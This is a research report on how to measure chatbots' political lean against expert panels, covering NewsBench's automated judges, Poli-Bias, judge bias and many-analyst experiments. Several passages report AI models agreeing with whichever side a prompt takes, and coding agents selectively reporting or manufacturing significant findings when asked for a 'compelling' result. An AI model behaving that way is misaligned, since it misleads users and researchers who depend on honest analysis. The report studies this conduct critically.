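A limited search found no blind comparison of models and experts on politically contested questions that scored the answers for lean. Several studies come close. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which GPT-4's political messages were about as persuasive as those of professional consultants. But persuasiveness is not a measure of lean, because a message can be one-sided without persuading anyone.

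*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) examined political ideology in 1,394 pairs of articles from Wikipedia and Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. But language models did the scoring, and Wikipedia's volunteer editors are not an expert panel. Li and Bakker studied notes on X rated by people from across the political spectrum, but the human writers were volunteers and the raters judged helpfulness.

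A direct test would need human authors from each side of every issue. On abortion, for example, one author might be a lawyer who supports legal abortion and another a lawyer who opposes it. If all the authors came from one side, the model could look biased just for including the other side's arguments.

The experts and the model should get the same instruction, such as to explain the dispute to an undecided reader. An expert who thinks they are writing an opinion column will seem more biased than one who is trying to inform. The experts and the model also need the same access to sources, and the experts need enough time to use them. The organisers should choose the questions by a published rule and ask people on both sides to check the wording.

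The answers should be similar in length and style. The law professors' study shows that a word limit alone may not be enough, so researchers should also report the remaining differences and check whether they affect the scores. A human editor could remove headings and bullet points from every answer. Using a language model to rewrite the experts' answers would be risky because it could change the answers' lean.

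Removing names doesn't fully hide who wrote an answer. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral judgements by GPT-4 and by people without knowing the source. They preferred GPT-4's, but when asked, they identified the source more often than chance. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to that study, attributes the preference to style and notes that the human judgements came from undergraduates. In a test of lean, graders should guess the source of each answer after scoring it. If the results change when the analysis includes only the answers whose source they guessed wrong, beliefs about the source probably affected the scores.

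The graders should also come from each side of the issue. They could score an answer's direction from −3 (strongly favours the left-wing side) to 3 (strongly favours the right-wing side), and score its accuracy separately. The researchers would average the scores within each group of graders and take the midpoint of the two averages, so that a larger group would not count for more. The graders would also record whether the answer takes a position at all, to identify answers that seem neutral because they are empty.

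The table shows invented results from such a test. The last column shows what the figures would be if the graders gave a truly neutral answer 0.4 instead of 0.

| Author of the answers | Average score | Score after correcting the graders' error |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing experts | −1.0 | −1.4 |
| Right-wing experts | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Average of the two expert groups | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Model | −0.4 | −0.8 |

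An error that affects every answer equally does not change the differences between them, so the model is 0.5 points to the left of the experts' average in both columns. But the error changes the model's distance from neutral. The model is closer to neutral than either group of experts in the first column, and no closer than the right-wing experts in the second. Whether a model counts as less biased than experts therefore depends on where the graders place neutral. Using graders from both sides makes a large error less likely, but their mistakes may not cancel exactly.

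The experts' average can also mislead on its own. In the first column it is almost exactly neutral, although each group's answers clearly lean to one side. A reader who consults one expert gets one of those answers, not the average. The researchers should therefore report how far each group is from neutral as well as how far the model is from the experts' average.

A test of this kind would also need more questions than the law professors' study had. Suppose the lean of the model's answers and the lean of the experts' answers vary independently from question to question, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. With 40 questions, the estimated difference between the model and one group of experts would have a 95% margin of about ±0.44 points, so a difference of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. Reducing the margin to ±0.2 would take about 190 questions.

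One answer per question from the model and from each side would then make 570 answers. In a trial that Salinas and colleagues ran before the professors began judging, comparing two short answers took about 45 seconds on average. If scoring one answer took as long, a grader could score all 570 in about seven hours.

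## Automated judges built to reproduce expert verdicts

One person can grade a few hundred short answers in a day, but testing several chatbots on the news produces far more material, and the questions change every month. The four chatbots in Forum AI's NewsBench wrote about 12,500 answers containing roughly 190,000 checkable claims. At five minutes per claim, one person working full-time would need about eight years to check them all. Speed also matters because, as Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* points out, millions of people turn to chatbots within hours of a crisis, when no panel of experts is available to grade the answers.

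Forum AI has experts grade a sample, then uses their grades to build automated judges that grade the rest. The results are reliable only to the extent that these judges reach the verdicts the experts would have given.

### How Forum AI builds a judge

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, describe the company's method, which has five steps:

1. Senior practitioners, such as former intelligence directors and policymakers, look at real answers from models. Interviewers ask what they noticed, what they would check and what would change their minds.
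2. A small internal group turns the interviews into written standards. Each standard has a rating scale and a space for the grader's reasons.
3. Other specialists try out the standards on models' answers without seeing one another's grades.
4. When the specialists keep disagreeing about a standard, the team rewrites it. Agreement on how to classify a cited source rose from 0.74 to 0.82 this way, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A senior expert settles the remaining disagreements case by case.
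5. Engineers write instructions for a commercial language model, compare its grades with the experts' and revise the instructions where the two differ most. The standards stay fixed at this stage, so the judge has to move towards the experts.

Forum AI writes in *How We Pick the Right Experts to Evaluate AI* that it looks for experts who can set out opposing views fairly and have a public reputation to protect, and that it treats exact partisan balance as less important.

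The neutrality judge follows a flowchart that begins with the type of question. If a user asks for the case against a wealth tax, the answer should make that case, which counts as neutral, and a refusal fails. If a question contains a false or loaded premise, the answer should correct it without swinging to the other side. If a user asks what the government should do, the answer should present the main positions without steering the user towards one. The judge passes or fails each answer, and a second judge labels the failures as left-leaning, right-leaning or neither, in the American sense of left and right.

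Wilde and colleagues accept that reasonable people could draw these lines elsewhere. The full flowcharts are proprietary, so outsiders can't see exactly where Forum AI drew them.

### What NewsBench found

In May 2026 Forum AI put 3,135 prompts to four models through the companies' APIs, with web search available. (Its launch announcement counts 3,136.) Nearly half of the prompts came from Reddit and other places where people discuss politics online. Experts wrote roughly a quarter, and the rest were synthetic. According to Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, almost a quarter of all answers failed the neutrality check.

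The first two columns of figures below come from the white paper. The last two are upper limits calculated from them, assuming that every failure had a clear direction.

| Model | Failed neutrality | Lean among failures with a direction | Left-leaning share of all answers, at most | Right-leaning share of all answers, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 25.2% | 15.5 left to 1 right | 24% | 2% |
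| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.8% | 12.7 left to 1 right | 17% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.0% | 4.9 left to 1 right | 14% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.9% | 4.2 right to 1 left | 6% | 24% |

The ratios exaggerate some differences between the models. Claude's ratio is more than twice Gemini's, but the two failed neutrality about equally often. At most 17% of Claude's answers leaned left, compared with 14% of Gemini's, and Claude's ratio is high mainly because so few of its answers leaned right. Grok has the smallest ratio but failed most often.

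The mix of prompts also affects the ratios. Forum AI tested the statements "voter ID laws protect democracy" and "voter ID laws threaten democracy". Grok leaned right, taking the right-wing position both times. ChatGPT also failed both times, but by agreeing with whichever statement it received. A model that does this will seem to lean whichever way more of the prompts slant. Forum AI wrote some synthetic prompts to even out the slant, but the white paper breaks the prompts down by origin, not political direction, so readers can't check how well this worked.

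The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg story, led with a larger figure: 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. This figure counts an answer with one wrong date the same as one that argues for a party, so it doesn't measure bias. Nearly 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% must have failed only on bias or sourcing, but the announcement doesn't separate the two.

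The calibrated models judged the 12,542 answers, although the announcement describes the answers as "expert-judged". Human experts graded about 2,500 items to build and test the judges, and many of those items were single claims or citations rather than whole answers.

Forum AI sells evaluations. It launched with $3 million in funding, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Meta Executive, CNN Anchor Campbell Brown Launches Forum AI*, and its methods paper mentions tests designed for particular customers. Alarming results help advertise such a service, though AI companies that test their own models have a more direct conflict of interest. Forum AI's results may still be right, but its incentive makes outside checks important. These are difficult because Forum AI keeps its prompts secret to stop companies from tuning their models to the test. When Bloomberg asked for comment, Anthropic said it would welcome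 the chance to review the underlying data.

### What 86% agreement means

Forum AI announced that its judges reached 86% agreement with the consensus of its experts. This figure probably comes from a test in the white paper, in which the neutrality judge gave the experts' verdict on 86% of 159 answers that the team had held back while building it. Holding answers back is good practice, because a judge can look better than it is on examples that engineers used to adjust it. With 159 answers, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way.

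The "consensus" on each of these answers came from two specialists, plus a senior expert when they disagreed. The white paper does not give the total number of experts, but it reports their agreement with each other as Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement. The judge's figures in the table are its weighted recall, which equals the share of items on which it gave the experts' final verdict.

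| Task | Agreement between experts (alpha) | Judge gave the experts' final verdict | Items tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of source (six categories) | 0.83 | 79% | 146 |
| State-controlled outlet or not | 0.69 | 97% | 147 |
| Neutral or not | 0.72 | 86% | 159 |
| Left, right or neither | 0.65 | 78% | 99 |
| Claim true or false | 0.39 | 74% | About 300 |

The 86% describes only the neutrality judge. The ratios depend on another judge, which decides whether a failure leans left or right and matched the experts 78% of the time. The experts' agreement with each other on this task fell just short of Forum AI's target of 0.67, and their agreement on factual claims fell far short. Wilde and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement about claims to differences in how strictly the experts applied the standard, for example when judging a claim that "most states" hold some opinion.

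The judge's percentages include agreement by luck, which Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected measure, takes out:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a group of experts each pass 76% of answers. The arithmetic used for the law professors gives 63.5% agreement by chance. If they actually agree on 86% of answers, kappa is (0.86 − 0.635) / (1 − 0.635), or about 0.62. Their agreement is therefore 62% of the way from chance to perfect, which is respectable but less impressive than 86% sounds.

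Correcting for chance agreement can matter a lot, as it does for the factual judge. Forum AI made sure that 20% of the claims in its test were false, so a judge that called every claim true would have agreed with the experts 80% of the time. That is more often than the real judge did, yet the kappa for such a judge would have been zero. The real judge caught about three quarters of the false claims, and its kappa works out at roughly 0.4.

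Kappa also depends on how many answers in the test were neutral. Goldfarb and colleagues deliberately included extra examples of rare verdicts, and only answers that failed the neutrality check went on to the test of lean. The lean test had 99 answers, so about 62% of the 159 answers in the neutrality test probably failed. With that mix, chance agreement is only about 53%, and the neutrality judge's kappa is about 0.70.

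This is close to the experts' agreement with each other, and Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that their judges reproduce the expert consensus about as well as experts agree among themselves. But this comparison makes the judge look better than it should. An alpha of 0.72 implies that the two specialists disagreed on about 13% of the answers. When they disagreed, the final verdict had to match one of them, so on average each specialist departed from it only about 6.5% of the time. The judge departed from it 14% of the time, about twice as often. However, the specialists had an advantage because their votes helped decide the final verdict. It would be fairer to compare the judge with a third specialist who had no say in the verdict.

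### From agreement to failure rates

A judge that usually agrees with experts can still give a badly wrong failure rate. Suppose the neutrality judge wrongly fails 14% of neutral answers and wrongly passes 14% of slanted ones, and that experts would fail 120 of every 1,000 answers. The judge would correctly fail 103 of those 120, but it would also fail 123 of the 880 neutral answers. Its failure rate would be 23%, almost exactly what NewsBench found, while the experts' rate would be 12%.

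The judge may make fewer mistakes than this on ordinary answers, because Forum AI's test items seem harder than usual. The published figures imply that the factual judge rejected about a quarter of the true claims in its test. Yet it marked only about 1% to 4% of the claims in the chatbots' answers as false, so it can't have rejected true claims that often there. Forum AI could settle this by asking experts to grade a few hundred of the 12,542 answers, chosen at random.

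Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable than the failure rates as long as the judge makes the same errors with every chatbot. That may not be true in NewsBench, because the judges are commercial models. Claude Opus 4.6 judged neutrality, GPT-5.4 judged lean, and a combination of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 checked the facts. GPT-5.5 was also one of the models tested, and it had by far the best record on facts, with no false claims in 91% of its answers. It may be more accurate, but a model might also tend to accept claims it would have made itself. The published agreement figures combine answers from several companies' models, so they can't show whether a judge was more lenient towards its own company's models.

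Forum AI also says that its calibrated judges far outperform ordinary models at matching its experts, but the evidence covers only the quality of sources. Goldfarb and colleagues asked two AI coding agents to devise their own scales for rating sources. The agents had one round of revision and could not see the experts' grades. The calibrated judge agreed with the experts on which sources were bad with a kappa of 0.79, compared with 0.30 and 0.03 for the agents.

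But nobody had told the agents what the experts counted as a bad source, which included any commercial content. The result therefore shows only that a model can't guess an organisation's rules, and an ordinary model might do just as well if given the finished standards. Even the calibrated judge was weaker on whole answers, where its scores for overall sourcing correlated at only 0.37 with the experts'.

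### Comparing judges with human annotators in Poli-Bias

*Poli-Bias* checks an automated judge in more detail. The study asked seven open models for a legal analysis of invented violations of international law, such as the bombing of an apartment building, then swapped the attacking and attacked countries and asked again. Claude Opus 4.5 compared the two analyses and scored unequal treatment from 0 to 3 on each of five dimensions, including loaded wording and the assignment of blame, for a maximum of 15. None of the seven models came from Anthropic, so the judge could not have favoured its own family.

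Two people scored 50 of these pairs without seeing the judge's scores. The researchers also tried a second judge, GLM-4.7, and measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises a large disagreement (0 against 3) more than a small one (1 against 2).

| Raters compared | Weighted kappa | Gave exactly the same score |
|---|---|---|
| The two annotators | 0.75 | 66% |
| Claude with each annotator | 0.54 and 0.46 | 46% and 44% |
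| GLM-4.7 with each annotator | 0.39 and 0.28 | 41% and 42% |

Both judges agreed with the annotators much less than the annotators agreed with each other, partly because the researchers deliberately made half of the sample hard by choosing the pairs on which the two judges disagreed most. On the other half, chosen at random, Claude's kappa rose to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the annotators. That half had only 25 pairs, and the 95% interval for Claude's kappa runs from 0.34 to 0.81, so Claude might match people well or rather poorly on typical cases.

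On the hard half, Claude's agreement with the annotators fell to 0.24, while the annotators still agreed with each other at 0.67. Two people applying the same rules could usually reach similar scores on the cases the judges handled poorly, so those cases were not hopelessly ambiguous.

The annotators for *Poli-Bias* were Master's students in language technology, not lawyers, so the paper compares automated judges with careful readers applying written rules rather than with experts. A specialist in international law might notice a difference between two legal arguments that both the students and the automated judges missed. The paper's kappas can't be compared directly with those from NewsBench because the tasks, scales and mix of cases were different.

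The study also measured how much bias the judge reported when there was none. The researchers reworded the opening line of a prompt, kept the countries the same and asked Claude to compare the two answers. On the prompts about rival countries, Claude gave these pairs an average of 2.54 points for unequal treatment, compared with 3.78 for pairs with the countries swapped. About two thirds of the apparent bias was ordinary variation between two answers to the same question, and only the remaining 1.24 points came from swapping the countries.

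Individual scores were unstable as well. Each judge scored every pair twice, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time, and Claude gave the same total both times for only 44% of pairs. The averages were much more reliable. GLM-4.7 consistently reported more bias than Claude, but the two judges ranked the seven models in nearly the same order (correlation 0.93). Automated judges may therefore be good enough to compare models over hundreds of answers, even when a verdict on any one answer is unreliable.

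### Verdicts that change with a name

A judge should give the same text the same verdict regardless of who wrote it. Federico Germani and Giovanni Spitale tested this in a study described in the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. They had four models write statements on 24 controversial topics, such as vaccine mandates and climate policy. The same models then gave 192,000 ratings of how much they agreed with the statements, sometimes with no author named and sometimes with the text attributed to another model or to a person of a certain nationality.

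The four models' ratings agreed more than 90% of the time when no author was named. When a label named an author, agreement between the models dropped, in some cases to nothing. All four models, including China's DeepSeek, rated a text lower when the label said a Chinese person had written it. On geopolitical topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, this label reduced DeepSeek's agreement by up to 75%. Most models also rated texts slightly lower when the label said another AI had written them.

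The models in this experiment rated their own agreement with a text, a looser task than checking it against written standards, so a calibrated judge might be less sensitive to names. The 90% agreement is also less reassuring than the university's headline suggests, because models that share a bias will agree with each other, and their agreement can't reveal it. For the same reason, adding a second judge, as Princeton's audit of ChatGPT did, guards against one model's quirks but not against a bias most models share.

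In *Poli-Bias*, replacing the names of rival countries with "Country X" and "Country Y" reduced the amount of bias that Claude reported by only 0.25 points out of 15, but it had a larger effect on which country Claude thought was favoured. Among pairs where Claude thought the analyses favoured one side, it judged that they favoured Israel 78% of the time with names visible and 50% with names hidden. The figure for the United States fell from 79% to 54%, and for Ukraine from 82% to 72%. Claude's own views of these countries could have influenced its verdicts, although hiding the names also removed facts that a fair judge might need.

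Such a change in direction would distort any measurement of lean. Answers about American politics often name many parties, politicians and newspapers, and any of these names could affect the judge's verdict. Researchers could test for this by swapping "Republican" and "Democrat" in an answer, along with the policies and politicians linked to each, and checking that the verdict switches sides.

### Judging questions that have no agreed answer

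Developers sometimes assume that a model that gives balanced answers will also be a balanced judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 900 questions, each with two defensible answers. The questions included moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political disputes, such as whether the DREAM Act, which would give legal status to some immigrants who arrived as children, is good for America. Where human answers were available, the researchers mostly kept questions on which no more than 70% of people chose the same side.

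Five models each answered questions directly and acted as judges. When answering directly, a model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. When judging, it read a short case for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and either scored each case from 0 to 10 or picked a winner, with ties allowed. The researchers limited the length of the cases and alternated their order so that neither length nor order would decide the result.

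The models were fairly neutral when they answered directly but much more likely to take a side when they judged, so neutrality in answering does not guarantee neutrality in judging. However, a fair judge should prefer the better-argued text whatever position it takes, just as a debate judge can vote for a team whose policy she opposes. Radharapu and colleagues found that the judges responded to the quality of reasoning and presentation. When the texts contained only a single word, such as "yes" or "no", the judges became extremely neutral, giving both sides very low scores.

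To separate the two explanations, researchers would need many pairs of texts on each question, with each side sometimes having the stronger case. A judge that still preferred the same side would have a bias. Some of the questions also divide the public more than they divide specialists. One is whether Adam and Eve were historical figures, and a judge that prefers the "no" case may only be following the evidence.

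Forum AI's neutrality judge doesn't pick a winner, which avoids part of this problem, but its own bias could still affect how it applies its rules. To decide whether an answer should have corrected a loaded premise, the judge must first decide whether the premise is loaded. For example, an answer to "Why do voter ID laws keep so many people from voting?" might simply list reasons. Under the same flowchart, a judge that treats the premise as true will pass that answer, while one that treats the effect as unproven will fail it.

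### Ratings of news outlets

Judging the choice of sources is similarly difficult, because it often means judging the outlets that published them. Researchers have compared models' credibility ratings of news outlets with experts' ratings and with the opinions of people across the political spectrum. The second comparison is useful because experts' ratings might be closer to one political group's than to another's, and a model that copied the experts would copy that lean too.

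A model's ratings of news outlets can correlate highly with experts' ratings and still be politically biased, as can its ratings of government agencies. Suppose experts rate outlets from 0 to 10, and a model gives the same ratings except that it takes one point off every right-wing outlet. The correlation would stay high, but a judge that used these ratings would mark down any answer that cited right-wing outlets, and would reward chatbots for avoiding them. Reporting the average difference from the experts separately for left-wing and right-wing outlets would reveal the bias.

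NewsBench reduces this risk by having its judge sort sources into types, such as scholarly, journalistic or commercial, instead of rating each outlet's reputation. A conservative and a progressive think tank therefore fall into the same category. The drawback is that the judge also treats a careful newspaper and a careless one alike, since both are journalistic.

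## How far experts themselves agree, and which way they lean

Any study that uses expert judgement as its baseline for measuring bias carries over any lean the experts share, so it matters how often experts agree and whether their politics affect their professional judgements. Experiments show that experts' ratings can depend on whose name is on a text or what a study concludes. The evidence that researchers' politics also affect what they find in data is weaker, and researchers dispute it.

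### Ratings that depend on the author or the conclusion

In *Who said or what said?*, Javdani and Chang (2023) asked 2,425 economists in 19 countries to evaluate statements by prominent economists. Each participant saw, at random, the name of a mainstream economist, the name of a less mainstream one with a different ideology, or no name, and did not know that the names varied. Agreement fell significantly when the same statement was attributed to the less mainstream economist. Yet 82% of the participants said that readers should judge a statement only by its content, according to a summary quoted in Tax Research UK's *The economic mainstream is biased* (2019).

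Javdani and Chang found that changing or removing the author's name affected economists' ratings similarly whether or not they specialised in the subject, and had no effect on their confidence in those ratings. The effect on ratings also differed substantially between economists with different politics. Economists may have had good reason to consider the name, since a respected specialist's record is evidence, especially for readers who know little about the subject. But then the name should have mattered less to specialists, and removing it should have made economists less sure of their ratings. The results are therefore good evidence that ideology or deference to authority affects economists' ratings, but they do not show whether the profession leans left or right.

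A study's conclusion can affect experts in a similar way. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, describe two experiments on peer review. In the older one, psychologists each reviewed one of two manuscripts about student activists who had occupied a campus building. The manuscripts differed only in their conclusion, and left-leaning reviewers gave higher marks to the version in which the activists had greater well-being than other students. In the other, Norwegian researchers gave a fictitious study's design higher marks when its conclusion supported left-liberal views. Hiding the source of an AI answer would not prevent this bias, because graders would still see the answer's conclusion.

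### Seventy-one teams and one dataset

Experts also produce the findings that some researchers use as a reference standard. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (2022), Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Expertise and prior beliefs barely predicted the results, and more than 95% of the variation was still unexplained after the organisers coded every decision they could identify.

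Borjas and Breznau re-examined 71 of these teams, which had estimated 1,253 statistical models. Before seeing the data, the teams' members had said whether immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed, and the table groups the teams by their answers. A negative estimate means that immigration reduces support for social programmes.

| Team's view of immigration | Teams | Average estimate | Average referee score |
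|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 31 | 0.014 | −0.33 |
| Moderate | 31 | −0.008 | 0.35 |
| Unfavourable | 9 | −0.019 | 0.03 |

The two groups' average estimates were close, but their statistically significant results differed more. Of the anti-immigration teams' estimates, 11.9% were significantly negative, compared with 2.8% of the pro-immigration teams' estimates. When Borjas and Breznau controlled for the teams' academic disciplines, skills, experience and size, the gap between the averages grew from 0.033 to 0.085 (standard error 0.031).

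Five design choices together accounted for about two thirds of the adjusted gap. For example, teams chose whether to measure immigration as the share of residents born abroad or as net migration per year, and whether to include all the available countries. The original analysis held such choices constant when testing for an effect of researchers' views. Borjas and Breznau argue that this hid the effect, because a researcher's politics would influence the estimate through those choices. But their main regression, with all its controls, explains only about 7% of the variation in estimates, so most of the disagreement between teams has other causes.

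Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reproduced these numbers but rejected the conclusion. The regression compares teams within categories of academic discipline, and four teams were alone in their categories. Their 80 estimates, which contradicted the ideology hypothesis, therefore had no influence on the result. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the categories to include these teams, the effect was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they used the original study's outcome measure and weighting. According to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, they fitted 84 models and found a significant effect only in Borjas and Breznau's preferred model and two close variants.

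In their reply, *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026), Borjas and Breznau deny that there was a coding error and see no reason to correct their conclusions. Their original paper included a check of 883 models, 88% of which showed an effect at the 10% significance level. The two pairs of researchers reached opposite conclusions from the same data, partly because they disagree about which models are reasonable.

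The result depends on how four teams are classified, which makes it fragile even if the classification was correct. The comparison also relies on only nine anti-immigration teams. A reader of Stats and Society points out that some libertarians favour immigration partly because they expect it to weaken support for the welfare state, so they would welcome a negative estimate. The study is therefore weak evidence that researchers' politics shaped their estimates, but it clearly shows that competent researchers can disagree widely about the same data.

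The referee scores are more encouraging for tests that use experts as graders. Four or five other participants reviewed each team's design without knowing which team had written it or what results it had produced. Pro-immigration teams outnumbered anti-immigration teams by more than three to one, yet their designs received the lowest average score. Referees who couldn't see the results showed no obvious sign of favouring their own side.

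### AI analysts with the same data

Several research groups have repeated this kind of experiment with coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own analyses. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration data to Claude Code and Codex and ran each agent 20 times. The agents' estimates stayed within the human range and varied no more than the human teams' estimates. A single run explored more methods than a single human team, but repeated runs of the same agent were less diverse as a group than the human teams.

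Two other studies found a narrower range among agents than among people. RM Compare's *When AI Beats Economists* (2026) describes how the economist Serafin Grundl asked three AI systems and 146 human teams how DACA, a US immigration programme, affected full-time employment. The median estimates were similar, but the human estimates included more extreme values, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026). In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) ran 150 agents on six questions about financial markets and found that the agents tried fewer methods than human teams had. Some of the agents' disagreements came from a single choice. On trading volume, whether they counted dollars or shares explained 95% of the variation.

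As with automated judges, agreement between AI analysts does not rule out a shared bias, and it can also come from copying. When Gao and Xiao's agents reviewed one another's work, the spread of their estimates hardly changed. It shrank dramatically when the agents saw the five top-rated reports, largely because they imitated those reports. Human experts could also copy one another, so their agreement is stronger evidence when they have answered separately.

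Prompts can steer AI analysts, though simply assigning a political view seems to affect newer models less. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports that agents with opposing personas reproduced 72% of the ideological gap among 42 human teams that had analysed the immigration data. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) repeated the experiment with three models. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, 13 of 18 with an anti-immigration persona found a significant negative effect, and 9 of 19 with a pro-immigration persona found a significant positive one. No agent using the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna reported a significant result that matched its persona. Alizadeh and colleagues also saw almost no change in the average estimate when they told their agents to hold anti-immigration beliefs.

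Asking AI agents for a particular kind of result affects their conclusions more than telling them a hypothesis is plausible. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) had agents run about 5,000 analyses of three datasets. Describing the hypothesis as plausible rather than implausible modestly changed how often the agents supported it. But agents strongly encouraged to look for confirmation supported it 34 to 66 percentage points more often than the most sceptical agents did.

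Newer models also respond to such requests. Gunsilius and colleagues created datasets in which an employment programme had no effect, then asked GPT-6-Luna for a "compelling, defensible finding". It reported a statistically significant result for 97 of 99 datasets, whereas a single analysis chosen in advance would produce one for about five. The researchers also sent it the immigration data with a request written as if from a pro-immigration think tank, then reran it on parts of the data. It chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis gave a significant result.

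Steering an agent towards a hypothesis can change its written conclusion but barely change its estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues told their agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. Claude Code's estimates changed little, but the number of its reports supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5.

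Expert review may not catch this kind of bias. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, a majority of human expert reviewers passed 78% of the agents' analyses, even though those analyses reached opposing conclusions. Each analysis could be defensible, and the bias could come from choosing which one to report. Human researchers seem to select analyses this way too. In the immigration study, 13.5% of the analyses they reported were among the most extreme 5% of those that plausible methods would produce.

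### The limit that disagreement sets

Suppose three members of a five-person panel support a proposition and two oppose it. A model that sides with the majority agrees with 60% of the experts, the highest rate any single answer can reach. The experts agree with one another less often, because only four of the ten possible pairs (40%) are on the same side.

A model's highest possible agreement with individual experts on any question is the share of them who give the modal answer. In Gürdal and Torul's data, economists gave the modal answer 52.4% of the time, so no model could match their individual votes more often than that. A model that always gave the modal answer would still agree with economists more often than they agree with each other, which is 39% of the time. Researchers should report the maximum next to the model's score, because matching 45% of individual votes looks poor without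 it.

The choice of score also matters when experts disagree. Suppose three of the five experts answer "Agree" and two answer "Strongly Disagree". On a scale from 1 ("Strongly Disagree") to 5 ("Strongly Agree"), the votes are 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, with a mean of 2.8. The table compares three models that each answer the question many times. The last column gives Santurkar and colleagues' alignment score, which is 1 when the model's answers have the same distribution as the panel's.

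| Model's answers | Matches the modal answer | Distance between the model's mean and the panel's | Alignment with all the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "Agree" | 100% | 1.2 | 0.70 |
| Always "Uncertain" | 0% | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| "Agree" 60% of the time, "Strongly Disagree" 40% | 60% | 0 | 1.00 |

Scoring a model against the experts' most common answer penalises any other answer, including doubt that the split among experts would justify. It also treats a 3–2 majority like a unanimous vote. Scoring against the mean answer penalises taking a side and rewards "Uncertain", although no expert on this panel was uncertain.

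Scoring against the full distribution penalises consistency. The model in the last row gets a perfect score even though it gives different users opposite answers. Asking the model to estimate how the panel voted, and scoring that estimate against the actual votes, would be more useful. The model could then score well by telling every user that most of the panel agrees and a large minority strongly disagrees.

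A small panel can also have a different majority view from the profession as a whole. If 60% of a profession supports a proposition, a random panel of five will have a majority against it about 32% of the time. For a panel of 41, the chance is about 10%. On closely divided questions, a model may get a different score just because different experts served on the panel.

### Four ways to choose a panel

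The mix of views on a panel affects where it places neutral. Suppose every expert with a strong view on immigration places neutral one point too close to their own side, while moderates place it correctly. A panel with the same mix of views as the 71 teams would then place neutral about 0.3 points too far towards the pro-immigration side, so a truly neutral answer would look slightly anti-immigration.

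Recruiting equal numbers from each party could remove this error if the two groups' errors are about the same size. Outsiders can check the balance by counting, and each side has a reason to accept the result. But parties do not always match the sides of an issue, and people who belong to no party may be left out. Balance can also make a nearly settled question of fact look open if almost all specialists accept a finding and the few who reject it belong to one party. Where one side has few experts, organisers may also have to accept less qualified people.

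Forum AI values fair-mindedness and a public reputation over a "perfectly balanced nose count" when choosing experts, since a public reputation makes them harder to pressure. It also mixes professions, because a former policymaker, an investigative journalist and an academic may each notice distortions that the others miss. The best argument for favouring fair-mindedness over balance is that grading fairly is a skill, and two opposing partisans who can't recognise a good argument from the other side don't gain that skill by sitting on the same panel.

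Dispassionate people are hard to identify. An organiser may think that those who share its outlook are the most reasonable. Experts' accounts of their own impartiality are a poor guide, since most of the economists Javdani and Chang surveyed thought an author's views should not matter. An expert whose colleagues mostly hold one view may also lose standing by rejecting it, which can discourage dissent. Before appointing candidates, organisers could ask them to grade pairs of answers that make equally good cases for opposite sides, then publish how often each candidate favoured one side.

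Organisers can also choose panels by professional standing, as the Clark Center does. This works best on technical questions of fact, because other specialists have spent years checking the candidates' work. Organisers can also set the criteria before they know what the panel will be asked. However, a profession that leans one way may give the highest standing to people who share that lean, and a panel of its leading members would not reveal the problem. Javdani and Chang's results suggest that economists judge a statement partly by how mainstream its author is, so standing may reflect conformity as well as good work. Eminent people may also know little about the question being asked.

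Random selection prevents organisers from picking experts who will give the result they want. It is also the only one of the four methods that supports a conventional margin of error for the opinion of a whole profession. But it reproduces the profession's lean, and the sample can be unrepresentative if some experts decline to take part. Someone must also decide which profession to sample. On immigration and welfare, economists, sociologists and political scientists could all claim to be the relevant experts. More than half of the researchers in the 71 teams were sociologists.

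A reasonable compromise would be to publish a minimum standard of competence and draw names at random from the people who meet it, with enough from each side of the issue to compare the two groups. Researchers could report each group's verdict as well as the combined one. The exact balance of the panel matters little if the groups agree, but if they disagree, readers can see that a different panel might have reached a different verdict.

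### Questions of value

Experts who accept the same estimates of immigration's effects can still disagree about whether a country should admit more immigrants, because they weigh the migrants' gains and the wages of low-paid workers differently. Even a perfectly chosen panel could not settle that question. Scoring a model against the panel's majority therefore rewards it for sharing the panel's priorities. A larger panel would measure those priorities more precisely, but it would not make them a better standard for judging the model.

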